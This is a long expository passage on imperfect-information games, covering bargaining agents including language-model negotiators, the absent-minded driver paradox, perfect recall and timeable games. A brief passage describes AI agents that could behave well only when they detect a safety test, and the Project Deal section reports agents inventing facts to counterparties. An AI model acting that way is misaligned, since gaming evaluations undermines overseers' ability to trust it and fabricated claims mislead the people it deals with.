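The program did best when it used the true valuation or the exact probabilities, worse when it treated all valuations as equally likely, and worst when it used either of two fixed, incorrect guesses. The neural network started at about the level of equal probabilities and, with more data, became as good as the exact calculation. Against the strongest of three opponents, an agent that learned by trial and error, without planning ahead or guessing valuations, still did worse after 20,000 games than the program that treated all valuations as equally likely.

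### Trained agents against people

To play against people, an agent also needs some idea of how they negotiate. Li and colleagues built a pool of strategies without human data. They started with a simple strategy, trained a good reply to it and added the reply to the pool, then repeatedly trained replies to mixtures of the pool and added those. During a game, their agents guess the other side's valuation and update the probability that the other side is using each strategy in the pool.

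The study recruited 346 people online and paid them for each point they earned. The players saw the pool, their own values and the proposals, and had two minutes per game. Four of the five agents used the method above. Li and colleagues had picked these four from more than 100 for being competitive, cooperative or fair. The fifth had learned by trial and error against copies of itself.

| People played with | People's average score | Other side's average score | Average of both |
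|---|---|---|---|
| another person | 6.93 | 6.93 | 6.93 |
| the fair agent | 7.39 | 5.98 | 6.69 |
| the cooperative agent | 6.71 | 6.17 | 6.44 |
| the trial-and-error agent | 5.86 | 6.50 | 6.18 |
| competitive agent 2 | 6.00 | 5.54 | 5.76 |
| competitive agent 1 | 5.14 | 5.49 | 5.30 |

Only the fair agent came close to the joint score of two people, falling about 3% short, which is within the margin of error. With the first competitive agent, the joint score was 24% lower. Both competitive agents also earned less for themselves than the fair one did. They had been selected through play against other programs, which evidently didn't prepare them well for playing with people. The trial-and-error agent earned the most, but partly at the expense of its human partners.

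Pairs of people reached a deal in 482 of 483 games, and people paired with the agents did so in 526 of 547. These comparisons use human pairs as the baseline, so they don't measure gains that human pairs also miss.

Li and colleagues suggest that the fair agent may have adapted well because it considered many opponent strategies possible. That would fit the example above, where player 1 went wrong by ruling out too much. But this agent also valued moves by the product of both sides' scores, which favors balanced deals, so the experiment does not separate the two explanations.

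### An outside offer that a player may disclose

In Deal or No Deal, all players get 0 if they don't reach an agreement. Real negotiators often have a fallback, and its value may be their most important secret. In *Policy Abstraction and Nash Refinement in Tree-Exploiting PSRO*, Konicki, Chakraborty and Wellman (2025) give players a fallback whose value is private and call the resulting game BARGAIN.

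Each player has a private outside offer, a bundle of items they get if the talks fail. A player can accept the last proposal, walk away, or make a new proposal with or without a signal. The signal is H if the player's outside offer is worth more than a fixed threshold (5 out of 10 in the experiments) and L otherwise. Players cannot falsify the signal.

Suppose player 1 opens with proposal x. Leaving the valuations aside, there are four possible histories, depending on whose outside offers are high:

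| Player 1's and player 2's outside offers | Player 2 has seen, if player 1 reveals | Player 2 has seen, if she doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| H, H | (own H, x, her H) | (own H, x, no signal) |
| L, H | (own H, x, her L) | (own H, x, no signal) |
| H, L | (own L, x, her H) | (own L, x, no signal) |
| L, L | (own L, x, her L) | (own L, x, no signal) |

If player 1 reveals her signal, player 2 can tell all four histories apart. If she doesn't, the first two histories form one information set and the last two form another. In the full game, he remains uncertain about her valuation and the exact worth of her outside offer even if she reveals her signal.

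Player 2 also observes her silence. The rules let her attach a signal, so he can ask why she did not. A player with a good outside offer has a reason to reveal it, since it shows that she can afford to turn down a poor deal. Suppose H and L are equally likely at first, players with H reveal it three-quarters of the time, and players with L never do. By Bayes' rule, the probability of H after silence is

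(1/2 × 1/4) / (1/2 × 1/4 + 1/2 × 1) = 1/5

If players with a good outside offer (H) always revealed it, silence would prove that a player had a poor one (L), so players with L could not hide it by staying silent. In BARGAIN, silence in the first round is weaker evidence of L if players with H sometimes wait and reveal their offer later.

### What the equilibrium computations found

BARGAIN is too large to solve directly, so Konicki and colleagues build a small approximate game tree and solve it. They then train new strategies as replies to the solution, add them to the tree and repeat. To find out which kind of equilibrium should guide this process, they measure regret, the sum of what each player could still gain by switching to a best reply in the full game.

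When the process extended the tree at four or eight information sets per round, it approached zero regret faster with subgame perfect equilibria than with ordinary Nash equilibria. The advantage was less consistent with other settings. One explanation, from Konicki and colleagues, is that a Nash equilibrium may rest on empty threats, which make it easy to exploit in the full game, so training replies to it is a poor use of effort.

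In their 2026 paper, Konicki and colleagues found no clear winner between ordinary Nash equilibrium and perfect Bayesian equilibrium, which also keeps track of beliefs. Ordinary Nash did slightly better with four information sets per round, and perfect Bayesian equilibrium did slightly better with eight. Once both players had revealed their signals, large parts of the approximate tree had only information sets with a single history. They suggest that this left too little uncertainty for tracking beliefs to help more, even in a game about hidden offers.

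This may be partly because each of the five test games had fixed valuations, whereas valuations in Deal or No Deal change from one play to the next. One pool consisted of five identical items, so each item had to be worth 2 to both players. The result is therefore weak evidence about how useful beliefs are when a negotiator has to work out what the other side wants.

### Messages that need not be true

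Lewis's players could also write to each other, as most agents based on language models can. A message is an action that adds the same text to both players' observed histories. In BARGAIN, a player can send the signal H only if it is true, so H removes histories from the other side's information set. A message such as "I only want the hats" removes none, because a player can write it whether or not it is true.

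The sentence can still change the probabilities. In the pool of one book, two hats and three balls, only one of the 14 valuations, 0-5-0, makes it true. If only players with 0-5-0 write it, it is certain to be true. If they always write it and players with any other valuation write it one time in ten, the probability that it is true is 1/(1 + 13 × 0.1), or 43%. If everyone writes it equally often, the probability stays at 1/14.

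The rules must also define which messages can make a deal. *Iterative Policy Optimization* (2025) trains language models on Deal or No Deal. The models discuss their preferences in plain text, but a deal requires a proposal and an acceptance in a fixed format, so writing "I agree" has no effect. Each model receives only its own values, and the program repeats them before every turn because the models otherwise drift away from them in long conversations. Using an observation function assumes that a player retains its earlier signals, but the designer may have to ensure that a language model does.

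### Do language-model agents use what they learn?

Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, tested whether language-model agents benefit from knowing the other side's preferences. The agents bargained over several issues at once, and in some runs one side received information about what the other wanted. The informed agents described these preferences accurately and early in their written reasoning, but did not reliably get better deals. They often offered the other side what it wanted without asking for what mattered most to themselves. The opening offers influenced the final agreement more than the agents' actual valuations did. Requiring the agents to name what they wanted in return for each concession made single turns look more strategic but did not make the deals more efficient.

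Weak inference is therefore not the only problem. In the example with player 1, these agents would have worked out that player 2 wants the book, but might still have given it to him without asking for the hats.

*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) also finds that language models bargain cautiously and accept most offers. In the same game, people made concessions out of a sense of fairness, while programs that update their beliefs by Bayes' rule bargained aggressively and rejected many offers. Total gains could still look similar, so a study that reports only totals would miss these differences.

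The agreement rate is an even weaker measure. In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, Albayaydh and Zhao (2026) ran 30 trials per condition with two language models that had private valuations. The models agreed in about 97% and 93% of trials in free conversation, and in all trials with a structured protocol. But they also settled for fair-looking splits and conceded too early. Two sides can agree every time and still miss part of the possible gain by splitting evenly. Suppose two issues are worth 2 and 1 to one side, and 1 and 2 to the other. Splitting both issues evenly gives the two sides a total of 3, a quarter less than the 4 they would get if each side took the issue it prefers.

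Private information can prevent even perfect reasoners from reaching the best possible total. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) therefore also compares its agents with a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, and reports the share of the possible gain they achieve both before and after subtracting losses from delay.

Agents can reveal private information through numbers alone. In *LLM Rationalis?* (2025), people and small language models bargained over a price between $225,000 and $235,000. When they could exchange only numbers, sellers based on two of the models, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini, revealed their reservation prices early. People reliably settled near the midpoint.

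Practice didn't help much either in the study by Liu and colleagues. Two copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 model, played 20 rounds of a buyer-seller game with private limits and could read the record of earlier rounds. In most pairings, they did no better in the last five rounds than in the first five. Instructions to be cunning, desperate or fair-minded worked against some opponents but not others.

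The agents improved significantly when Liu and colleagues gave them an explicit opponent model. A second language model reads the record, summarizes how the opponent behaves and plays the opponent's part. The agent tries several possible messages on this simulated opponent and sends the one that leads to the best result. This replaces counting past actions, which is impractical with free text because people and programs rarely repeat a sentence exactly. Newer models have since overtaken those used in most of these studies, so the failures may be less common now. The gain from simulating the opponent suggests that at least part of the problem was how the agents used their information.

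### Agents that bargain for real people

In *Choose Your Agent* (2026), 243 people played bargaining games in groups of three with help from a language model that negotiated better than people in these games. The model was an advisor that suggested moves in one game, a coach that commented on the player's own ideas in another, and a delegate that could take over the turn in a third. Players preferred the advisor to the delegate by 44% to 19%, but only access to the delegate significantly increased the group's total gain. The model's proposals created more joint value than the players' own in all three games. When the model was an advisor or a coach, however, people changed or ignored its proposals and made the kind of trades they would have made without it.

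The agents in Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) traded real belongings. In December 2025, Anthropic had its Claude model interview 69 employees about what they wanted to sell and buy and at what prices. Each employee got a $100 budget and an agent, and the agents then haggled in a chat channel without consulting anyone. In the version that counted, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

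These agents knew less than a player in Deal or No Deal because they had to guess their own side's valuation as well as the other side's. Each agent's observed history began with an interview of less than ten minutes. One agent bought its owner a snowboard identical to the one he already had. Agents also invented facts in their messages, and one gave the excuse that it had been busy moving into a new place.

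Anthropic secretly ran three more versions of the market for comparison. In two of them, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a weaker model, instead of Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's best. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer; the median price in the market was $12. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no significant difference.

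People hardly noticed the difference, even though Anthropic's survey showed them their results from all four versions side by side. The survey did not tell them that the versions used different models. They rated the two models' deals as equally fair, and of the 28 who had Haiku in one mixed version and Opus in the other, 11 preferred their results with Haiku. The price differences show how buyers and sellers divided the gain from a trade, but not how much of the possible joint gain the agents missed.

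*LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (2026) places the language model between two real parties instead of on one side. The model keeps its information confidential and can propose a binding replacement for the parties' deal, which takes effect only if both accept. It resembles the mediator in Myerson and Satterthwaite's argument, who hears both sides' values in private. Either party can still mislead the model, but the parties can look for a better trade without first revealing their valuations to each other.

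## The absent-minded driver: a player who cannot tell two of his own turns apart

The negotiators in the last three cases lacked information about a network or about the other side. The driver has no opponent, and nature makes no moves. His only problem is that he can't keep track of what he has done.

Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, describe a man in a bar planning his drive home on the highway. To get home he must take the second exit, which is worth 4 to him. The first exit leads to a disastrous area and is worth 0. If he drives past both, he spends the night at a motel, which is worth 1. The exits look the same, and when he reaches one he can't remember whether he has already passed another. He knows this when he makes his plan.

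### An observation function that records nothing

The game has five histories:

| History h | To move | Driver has seen, f(h) | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| empty | driver | empty | |
| (continue) | driver | empty | |
| (leave) | game over | (disastrous area) | 0 |
| (continue, leave) | game over | (home) | 4 |
| (continue, continue) | game over | (motel) | 1 |

The driver observes nothing until the game is over, so his observed history is the same at both exits, and the two exits form one information set. Piccione and Rubinstein call this absent-mindedness, meaning that an information set contains both a history and a prefix of that history.

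De Jonge's textbook definition allows this function. The prefix condition holds because the empty sequence is a prefix of every sequence. The driver knows when it is his turn because he moves whenever he has observed nothing. The two conditions that De Jonge leaves out also hold, because the same actions are legal at both exits and the three endings look different. The definition does not require a player to observe his own actions.

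The model treats the driver as observing nothing at an exit, even though he plainly sees one. If each exit added the signal "exit ahead" to his observed history, he would have one signal at the first exit and two at the second, and could tell the exits apart by counting. An observed history never shrinks, so the model cannot remove a signal when he forgets passing an exit and has to represent him as never having noticed it.

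Piccione and Rubinstein also discuss a decision maker who learns the result of a chance move but has forgotten it by the time he makes a later choice. De Jonge's function can't represent this kind of forgetting, because the signal would have to disappear. Morrill and colleagues' version can, because a player keeps only the newest observation. But as Kovarik and Lisy point out, a chess referee would then have to repeat the whole game so far at every turn.

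### The best plan

With a single information set, the driver has only two strategies that don't involve chance. He can always leave, for a payoff of 0, or always continue, for a payoff of 1. Tossing a coin in the bar to choose between them gives an average payoff between 0 and 1, so it can't beat always continuing.

He does better if he randomises at the exits. Suppose he continues with probability p each time, independently. He gets home with probability p(1 − p) and reaches the motel with probability p², so his average payoff is

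4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p²

The derivative, 4 − 6p, is zero at p = 2/3, which gives an average payoff of 4/3. He then ends up in the disastrous area with probability 1/3, at home with probability 2/9, and at the motel with probability 4/9. Even tossing a fair coin at each exit would give him an average of 1.25.

John Isbell showed in 1957 that a lone decision maker can gain from randomising only if he is absent-minded. If he is not, he reaches each information set at most once in a play, so his average payoff is linear in the probabilities he uses there, and he loses nothing by always choosing the best action. The driver's payoff contains p² because the same probability applies at both of his turns.

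### Perfect recall, and a condition that guarantees it

A player's experience at a history is the sequence of information sets he has moved at and actions he took there, ending with his current information set. A player has perfect recall if any two histories in the same information set give him the same experience. The driver has imperfect recall because both exits are in the same information set but give him different experiences. At the first exit, his experience is just that set, and at the second it is that set, then "continue", then the set again.

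A simple addition to De Jonge's definition rules this out. Suppose that whenever player i takes an action, the first thing added to his observed history is a mark for that action, and that nothing else adds such a mark. Then player i has perfect recall.

To prove this, take any history h at which player i is to move, and write s for f_i(h). Suppose he took his first action after the history g. His observed history was then f_i(g), and the action's mark was added directly after it. By the prefix condition, later play could only add signals after that. The part of s before the first mark is therefore f_i(g), which identifies the information set where he acted, and the mark identifies his action. The same reasoning applies to every later mark. Since each of his actions leaves one mark and nothing else leaves any, s determines his whole experience. If h' is in the same information set as h, then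 f_i(h') = s, so both histories give him the same experience.

The mark has to come before any other new signal. Otherwise a bidder whose record reads "price, bid" couldn't tell whether he bid before or after hearing the price. Kovarik and Lisy's version of the observed history uses this order, with a player's own action first and then whatever he observes as a result. If the driver's record worked this way, it would read (continue) at the second exit, and he would get home every time.

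### Kuhn's theorem, and why it fails here

A player using a mixed strategy draws a whole plan at random before the game and follows it, while a player using a behavioural strategy draws an action separately at each turn. Kuhn proved in 1953 that, under perfect recall, for every strategy of either kind there is one of the other kind that gives every terminal history the same probability, whatever the other players do.

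To convert a mixed strategy into a behavioral strategy, the player discards, at each information set, the plans that would have kept him from reaching it. He then gives each action the share of the remaining probability that belongs to plans choosing it. With perfect recall, he made the same choices on the way to every history in the set, so he discards the same plans whichever history he is at. Multiplying the shares along a course of play gives the probability of drawing a plan that follows it. To convert a behavioral strategy into a mixed one, he draws an action for every information set in advance, using the behavioral strategy's probabilities.

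That second procedure never gets the driver home. He has only one information set, so drawing an action in advance commits him to the same action at both exits, and he either takes the first exit or drives past both.

The first can fail even without absent-mindedness. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a forgetful penalty taker. She chooses left or right before the whistle and again just before kicking, by which time she has forgotten her first choice. The shot works only if the two choices match. With a mixed strategy, she could choose left twice half the time and right twice half the time. If she instead randomises evenly at each turn, her choices clash half the time.

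As a result, this game has no Nash equilibrium in behavioural strategies. If either she or the goalkeeper favoured one side, the other player could exploit it, so both would have to choose each side with equal probability. But then she would average 0, and she could avoid the clashes and get 1 by always choosing the same side. An equilibrium in mixed strategies exists, but Tewolde and colleagues set it aside because she would need a form of memory to follow a randomly drawn plan.

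### Second thoughts at the exit

Once on the highway, the driver may want to change his plan even though nothing unexpected has happened. Suppose first that he can't randomise and has decided to continue. When he comes to an exit, it is equally likely to be the first or the second. Leaving would give him 0 or 4, an average of 2, while his plan gives him 1, so he wants to leave. But if his plan is to leave at any exit he reaches, he can't have passed one already, so this must be the first exit and he should continue after all.

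Randomising doesn't remove the problem. With p = 2/3, he reaches the first exit on every trip and the second on two trips out of three. Over many trips, 1/(1 + 2/3), or 60%, of the exits he comes to are first exits. Suppose he gives this probability to being at the first exit and considers a new rule, which is to continue with probability q here and at any later exit. His average payoff would be

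0.6 × (4q − 3q²) + 0.4 × (4 − 3q)

The second bracket is his average payoff if he is already at the second exit. The whole expression is largest at q = 1/3, where it equals 1.8. Keeping q at 2/3 gives only 1.6, so he seems to have a reason to abandon the best plan.

The only plan he wouldn't want to revise in this way is to continue with probability 4/9. Its expected payoff, calculated at the bar, is 32/27, or about 1.19, which is less than 4/3.

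Adam Grove and Joseph Halpern noted a related oddity: in the bar, the driver considers a payoff of 4/3 a fair exchange for giving up the trip, but at an exit he would refuse it, because he now values the same plan at 1.6. The values differ because the 60% belief is based on counting exits, not trips. A trip that ends at home or at the motel reaches two exits and so is counted twice, while a trip to the disastrous area is counted once.

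### The answer of Aumann, Hart and Perry

Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, accept that the driver has different things to consider at an exit than in the bar, but deny that there is any inconsistency. At an exit he can decide only what to do there. He can't also decide for the other exit, where he isn't. He does know that he will reason, or has reasoned, the same way at the other exit. So he should treat his behaviour there as given and compare the two actions open to him now:

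| Action at this exit | Average payoff if he continues with probability 2/3 at the other |
|---|---|
| leave | 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 |
| continue | 0.6 × (1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1) + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6 |

He is indifferent, so he has no reason to depart from his plan. No other plan passes this test, because he would prefer to continue if p were below 2/3 and to leave if it were above. On this view, the calculation that led to 1/3 went wrong because it let him choose for both exits at once, which he could do only in the bar. *The Forgetful Passenger*, a companion note by the same three economists, states the general rule that a decision that is optimal at the planning stage is also optimal when the time comes to act.

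A plan can pass this test without being optimal. In a longer version of the highway by Tewolde and colleagues, there are three exits. Leaving at the third is worth 6, and every other outcome is worth 0. A driver who always leaves gets 0. When he reaches an exit, he knows it must be the first, and if he continued just this once, he would leave at the second and still get 0. His plan therefore passes the test, although continuing with probability 2/3 at each exit would earn him 8/9 on average.

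### What remains disputed

Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, agree that a driver who can commit himself in the bar should commit to p = 2/3, but they disagree with Aumann and colleagues about what he may assume at an exit. Aumann and colleagues think he cannot control his choice at a later exit from this one. Piccione and Rubinstein ask why he should treat a change of mind as a one-off when he will soon face exactly the same situation. They also insist on the version without randomising, since a driver may have no coin to toss. In that version, the test of Aumann and colleagues has no solution, because a driver who always leaves would want to continue and one who always continues would want to leave.

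They also propose a test. Suppose a program calculates the rational strategy at each exit, then asks the driver whether to carry it out or to replace it for good with a program that continues with probability p*. A rational driver should presumably keep the strategy, whatever p* is. But if that strategy is to continue with probability 2/3, and he believes that he would have kept it at any earlier exit, then by the calculation above he should replace it for every p* between 0 and 2/3. Only the 4/9 strategy passes the test for every p*, and Piccione and Rubinstein admit that it would fail other tests.

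Others reach 2/3 from different assumptions. Halpern lets the driver reconsider only at the first exit, so his calculation is the same as in the bar. Piccione and Rubinstein object that a driver who confirms his plan has no reason to conclude that he is at the first exit. Gilboa, in *A Comment on the Absent-Minded Driver Paradox*, argues that in a proper model, two turns from one course of play never belong to the same information set. He replaces the driver with two agents, each equally likely to reach the first exit. Their only symmetric equilibrium is to continue with probability 2/3. But in another equilibrium, one agent always leaves and the other always continues. This gives an average payoff of 2, which no plan can achieve in the original game, so the two games are not quite equivalent.

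*The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) separates two assumptions: how the driver forms beliefs about where he is, and what he takes a change of action to imply. Under causal decision theory, changing his action at this exit has no effect on his action at the other, but under evidential decision theory it is evidence that he makes the same change there. The driver who wanted to switch to 1/3 followed neither theory, because he applied the change to a later exit but not to one he might already have passed.

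The best plan passes both tests if the driver pairs causal reasoning with the 60% belief, which counts exits, and evidential reasoning with beliefs that count trips. Every trip reaches at least one exit, so reaching one gives him no information about how his trip will end. Under evidential reasoning, his average payoff from a new rule of continuing with probability q is therefore still 4q − 3q², and he chooses q = 2/3. If he instead uses causal reasoning with a belief that counts each trip once and divides it evenly between the exits it reaches, he puts the probability of being at the first exit at 2/3. His expected payoff is then 4/3 for leaving and 5/3 for continuing, so he would abandon the plan.

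More recent work mostly supports 2/3. *Remarks on the absentminded driver* (2003) finds the danger that he will go back on his plan "only apparent", and *On the Foundations of Dynamic Games and Probability* (2025) also confirms the best plan, within a general theory of decisions over time. But *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) shows that the causal approach can fail in a wider class of problems, where the behaviour of others may depend on the agent's policy. In at least one of them, causal reasoning can't support the only optimal plan under any theory of beliefs that meets two modest conditions. The theory must give some probability to being each decision maker who might exist under the policy and simply carries it out, and no probability to situations that the policy rules out.

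### Why forgetting makes planning hard

The driver could find his best plan with a little calculus, but larger games are much harder. A player's average payoff is always a polynomial in the probabilities he chooses, like 4p − 3p². Tewolde and colleagues show in their 2023 paper how to turn any polynomial into a one-player game with imperfect recall, so finding the best plan is as hard as maximizing an arbitrary polynomial. A lone player with perfect recall can find an optimal plan in polynomial time, meaning the work grows only moderately with the size of the game. With imperfect recall, even deciding whether some plan reaches a given average payoff is NP-hard, which means a fast general method for it would also solve a large family of problems thought to have no fast solution. The problem is NP-hard even for games with a single information set and at most three moves.

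Games where players forget earlier moves but never confuse two turns of the same play are also NP-hard to solve in general. Fast algorithms exist for a special class called A-loss recall, in which all forgetting can be traced to a player's own past actions. *Simplifying imperfect recall games* (Gimbert, Paul and Srivathsan, 2025) extends these algorithms to some other games by reordering actions to produce equivalent games with A-loss recall.

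A player can also settle for a plan that passes the causal test, such as always leaving on the long highway. Such plans always exist, and Tewolde and colleagues note in their 2024 paper that a lone player can find one quickly to moderate precision. Plans that pass the evidential test also always exist for a lone player, but they are harder to find when a turn offers many actions. With several players, a Nash equilibrium may not exist. Deciding whether one does is among the hardest problems in a class that computer scientists believe is harder than NP.

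### Programs designed to forget

The three papers by Tewolde and colleagues give reasons for designing or modelling AI agents as forgetful, even though a computer can keep a perfect record. Poker programs discard unimportant details of earlier play so that they can represent the current situation in more detail, and the first programs to beat the best humans at no-limit Texas hold'em did this. Privacy can also require forgetting. For example, a driving assistant that takes over after a serious mistake has to judge how good the human driver is, but it is not allowed to store information about that person.

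Other agents have imperfect recall because they act in several places at once. A recommendation program running on many phones that are out of contact for a day resembles the driver at his exits. If every copy follows the same rule without randomising, all users see the same content and the program learns little. A team with limited communication can also be modelled as a single player who forgets at one member's turn what another member knew. Isbell suggested in 1957 that the forgetful player could be an organization with many agents.

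Safety tests in simulation raise the same issue. An agent that can tell a test from real use might behave well only in the test, much as some Volkswagen cars detected emissions tests and cut their emissions only then. So the test works only if the agent can't tell the two apart, which includes not remembering whether it has already acted in a simulation.

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall*, built the first set of benchmarks for such problems, with 61 instances drawn from simulation tests, the search for subgroups under privacy rules, and randomly generated games. Gurobi, a commercial solver that guarantees the best plan if it finishes, failed on all but tiny instances. The other methods looked only for plans that pass the causal test. The standard method, projected gradient descent, repeatedly adjusts the probabilities in the direction that raises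 the average payoff fastest. Regret matching instead gives more probability to actions that would have done better so far. Regret matching was usually orders of magnitude faster than projected gradient descent, and its plans were at least as good and often better.

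## Guessing who moved first: when the clock gives information away

The absent-minded driver could find his way home with a watch, because he reaches the second exit later than the first. A watch can also reveal hidden information in games where nobody forgets anything. *Timeability of Extensive-Form Games* (Jakobsen, Sørensen and Conitzer, 2018) gives a small example. A coin toss decides which of two players goes first. Each player in turn then guesses whether she went first, and gets 1 if she is right and 0 if wrong.

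### Two turns that look the same

Neither player sees the coin or hears the other's guess. In the table, g is the first guess and g' the second, and "result" stands for the word "right" or "wrong".

| History h | To move | f_1(h) | f_2(h) |
|---|---|---|---|
| empty | nature | empty | empty |
| (heads) | player 1 | (guess now) | empty |
| (heads, g) | player 2 | (guess now, g) | (guess now) |
| (heads, g, g') | game over | (guess now, g, result) | (guess now, g', result) |
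| (tails) | player 2 | empty | (guess now) |
| (tails, g) | player 1 | (guess now) | (guess now, g) |
| (tails, g, g') | game over | (guess now, g', result) | (guess now, g, result) |

Whether player 1 goes first or second, her observed history is (guess now). Her information set contains three histories. She goes first in (heads), and player 2 has already guessed in (tails, "first") and (tails, "second"). Player 2's information set has the same form. The functions meet all of De Jonge's requirements, and both players have perfect recall. Whatever a player guesses, she is right half the time.

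Suppose someone runs this game by tossing the coin at time 0, asking the first player at time 1 and asking the second at time 2. If the players know the schedule and have a clock, they know their positions and earn 1 each instead of 1/2. In effect, the clock adds a signal to each observed history. The players learn the time even though the rules of this game leave it out, whereas the time stamps on offers sent over a network were part of the rules.

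No other fixed schedule works. Player 1 must get her turn at time t1 whether she goes first or second, and player 2 must always get hers at time t2. But t1 has to be before t2 if the coin lands heads and after it if the coin lands tails.

Jakobsen and colleagues require at least one unit of time between successive moves, so the organiser cannot ask both players at once. Without that rule, players could hand in complete strategies at the start, and even games with imperfect recall would be playable. Asking both at once would also fail if the game were changed so that the second player got a turn only when the first had guessed correctly, because the organiser would have to wait for the first guess.

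### The cycle test

A game is timeable if every history can be assigned a clock time so that each action advances the time by at least one unit and all histories in the same information set have the same time.

We can test whether a game is timeable by drawing a graph with one point for each information set and one for each history at which nature moves. An arrow goes from one point to another whenever a single action can lead from a history in the first to a history in the second. Terminal histories can't be part of a cycle, so the graph can omit them. The game is timeable exactly when the graph has no cycle.

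To prove this, suppose first that the game is timeable. Every arrow then leads to a later time. Following a cycle would lead back to its starting point at a later time, which is impossible because each point has only one time.

Now suppose there is no cycle. Then some point has no incoming arrow. Otherwise we could walk backwards along the arrows forever and, since the graph is finite, we would eventually revisit a point, which would give a cycle. We give this point time 0 and remove it. The remaining graph has no cycle either, so it also has a point without incoming arrows, which gets time 1, and so on until none are left. Every arrow leads from a point removed earlier to one removed later, so every action moves the game forward by at least one unit of time. Histories in the same information set share a point and therefore a time.

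The coin game has three points, one for nature and one for each player. Heads gives an arrow from player 1 to player 2, and tails gives the reverse arrow, so there is a cycle. The driver's game also has a cycle, because continuing past the first exit leads from his only information set back to itself.

Dave's committee passes the test. Ann can pass a matter to Dave directly or through Bob and then Chloe. If Ann moves at time 1, Bob at 2 and Chloe at 3, Dave can always move at 4. But Ann's message must be held until time 4 even when she sends it directly to Dave. Otherwise, he could tell from the clock which route it took.

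An untimeable game can look ordinary. One example is Kovarik and Lisy's Unfair Matching Pennies, in which two players in separate rooms each choose heads or tails for a prize. A referee secretly picks who chooses first, collects that player's choice and then visits the other. If the first player chose heads, the referee tells the second. A player who hears nothing may be first, or may be second after the other chose tails. Either player's "heard nothing" information set can therefore come before the other's, so there are arrows in both directions between them. A player with a watch could work out whether she was first or second from how long the referee took to arrive.

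### Starting at a random time

A random schedule can't hide the order completely. If it did, each player's turn would have the same distribution of times in both positions, and so the same average time. These averages would then form a fixed schedule that hides the order, which we know is impossible.

A random schedule can come close, however. The organiser picks a whole number i from 1 to N − 1, all equally likely, then asks the first player at time i and the second at time i + 1. A player asked at time 1 knows that she is first, and one asked at time N knows that she is second. Any time in between has probability 1/(N − 1) of being the first player's turn and the same probability of being the second's, so by Bayes' rule a player asked then still gives each position a probability of 1/2.

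Neither player learns anything if i is between 2 and N − 2, which has probability (N − 3)/(N − 1). For N = 101, this is 0.98. In the other 2% of cases, only one player learns her position, so each player learns hers 1% of the time. With a clock, each player therefore guesses correctly with probability 0.99 × 1/2 + 0.01 = 0.505.

Jakobsen and colleagues measure such leaks by the total variation distance between the distributions of times at two histories in the same information set. To calculate it, they take every time that is more likely at the first history than at the second and add up the differences in probability. For N = 101, the first player's time is equally likely to be anything from 1 to 100, and the second player's anything from 2 to 101. Only time 1 is more likely for the first player, by 0.01, so the distance is 0.01. If a player has had earlier turns, the comparison covers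 the times of all her turns so far.

If this distance is never more than ε, payoffs lie between 0 and 1, and a player with perfect recall has at most m turns, then a clock can raise her expected payoff by at most mε. Without a clock, she can draw a time at each turn from the distribution for one fixed history in her information set, and act as she would if a real clock showed that time. This lowers her expected payoff by at most ε per turn compared with having the clock. In the coin game the bound is 0.01, twice her actual gain of 0.005.

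### Schedules longer than the age of the universe

Jakobsen and colleagues prove that every game has a random schedule with a distance as close to 0 as the organiser likes, but the schedule can take a long time. Their proof assumes that a player has had the same number of earlier turns at every history in an information set, so it doesn't cover the absent-minded driver.

The coin game needs time proportional to 1/ε. When players have several turns, they can also learn from the time between their turns. Suppose nature secretly gives three players the roles 1, 2 and 3, and the organiser then calls the roles in the order 2, 3, 3, 1, 1, 2. The players make no decisions, but nobody is supposed to find out her role. The player with role 2 waits while the other two players take all their turns, so the gap between her two turns is longer than their two gaps combined.

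To hide this, the organiser has to draw the gaps from an enormous range of lengths, so that a player can't tell whether her gap is long for the game she is in. Jakobsen and colleagues show that the schedule must sometimes last at least 2^(1/(2ε)) units. With ε = 0.01, that is 2^50 units, or about 36 million years if a unit is one second.

With three turns, a player can also compare the lengths of her two gaps, and hiding that comparison takes far longer. For every whole number r, there is a game with 16r + 3 players and at most 3r turns each in which the time required, for small enough ε, is at least a tower of r twos with 1/ε at the top. For r = 2, the game has 35 players with up to six turns each, and the time is at least 2^(2^(1/ε)).

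For any fixed c, some games still need such towers even if the organiser can make every player's clock run up to c times too fast or too slow. An exact schedule becomes possible only if he can distort the players' sense of time without limit. Jakobsen and colleagues mention that the twin paradox of relativity would achieve this, provided that the players can't feel the acceleration.

### The sneaking game

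Sometimes the timing of a player's signal causes the problem, and a small change to the game tree can fix it. In Kovarik and Lisy's sneaking game, one player tries to sneak up on another, and his skill determines whether he is detected. The following version fills in a few details. A chance move determines whether the sneaker is skilled, and he doesn't observe the result. If he is skilled, he sneaks up undetected and attacks on the next turn. If he is clumsy, the guard notices him and gets a turn before the attack. Different attacks work in the two cases, but the sneaker must choose one without knowing whether the guard has moved.

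There is no problem if the sneaker's record simply lists his own action and then the signal to attack. But suppose he also observes his own action at once, in the history that immediately follows it, and can tell which signals arrived together:

| Form of the record | If undetected | If detected |
|---|---|---|
| signals in a row | (sneak, attack now) | (sneak, attack now) |
| signals in batches | ({sneak, attack now}) | ({sneak}, {attack now}) |

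With batches, he receives one batch if undetected and two if detected, so he can tell the cases apart and his information set splits in two.

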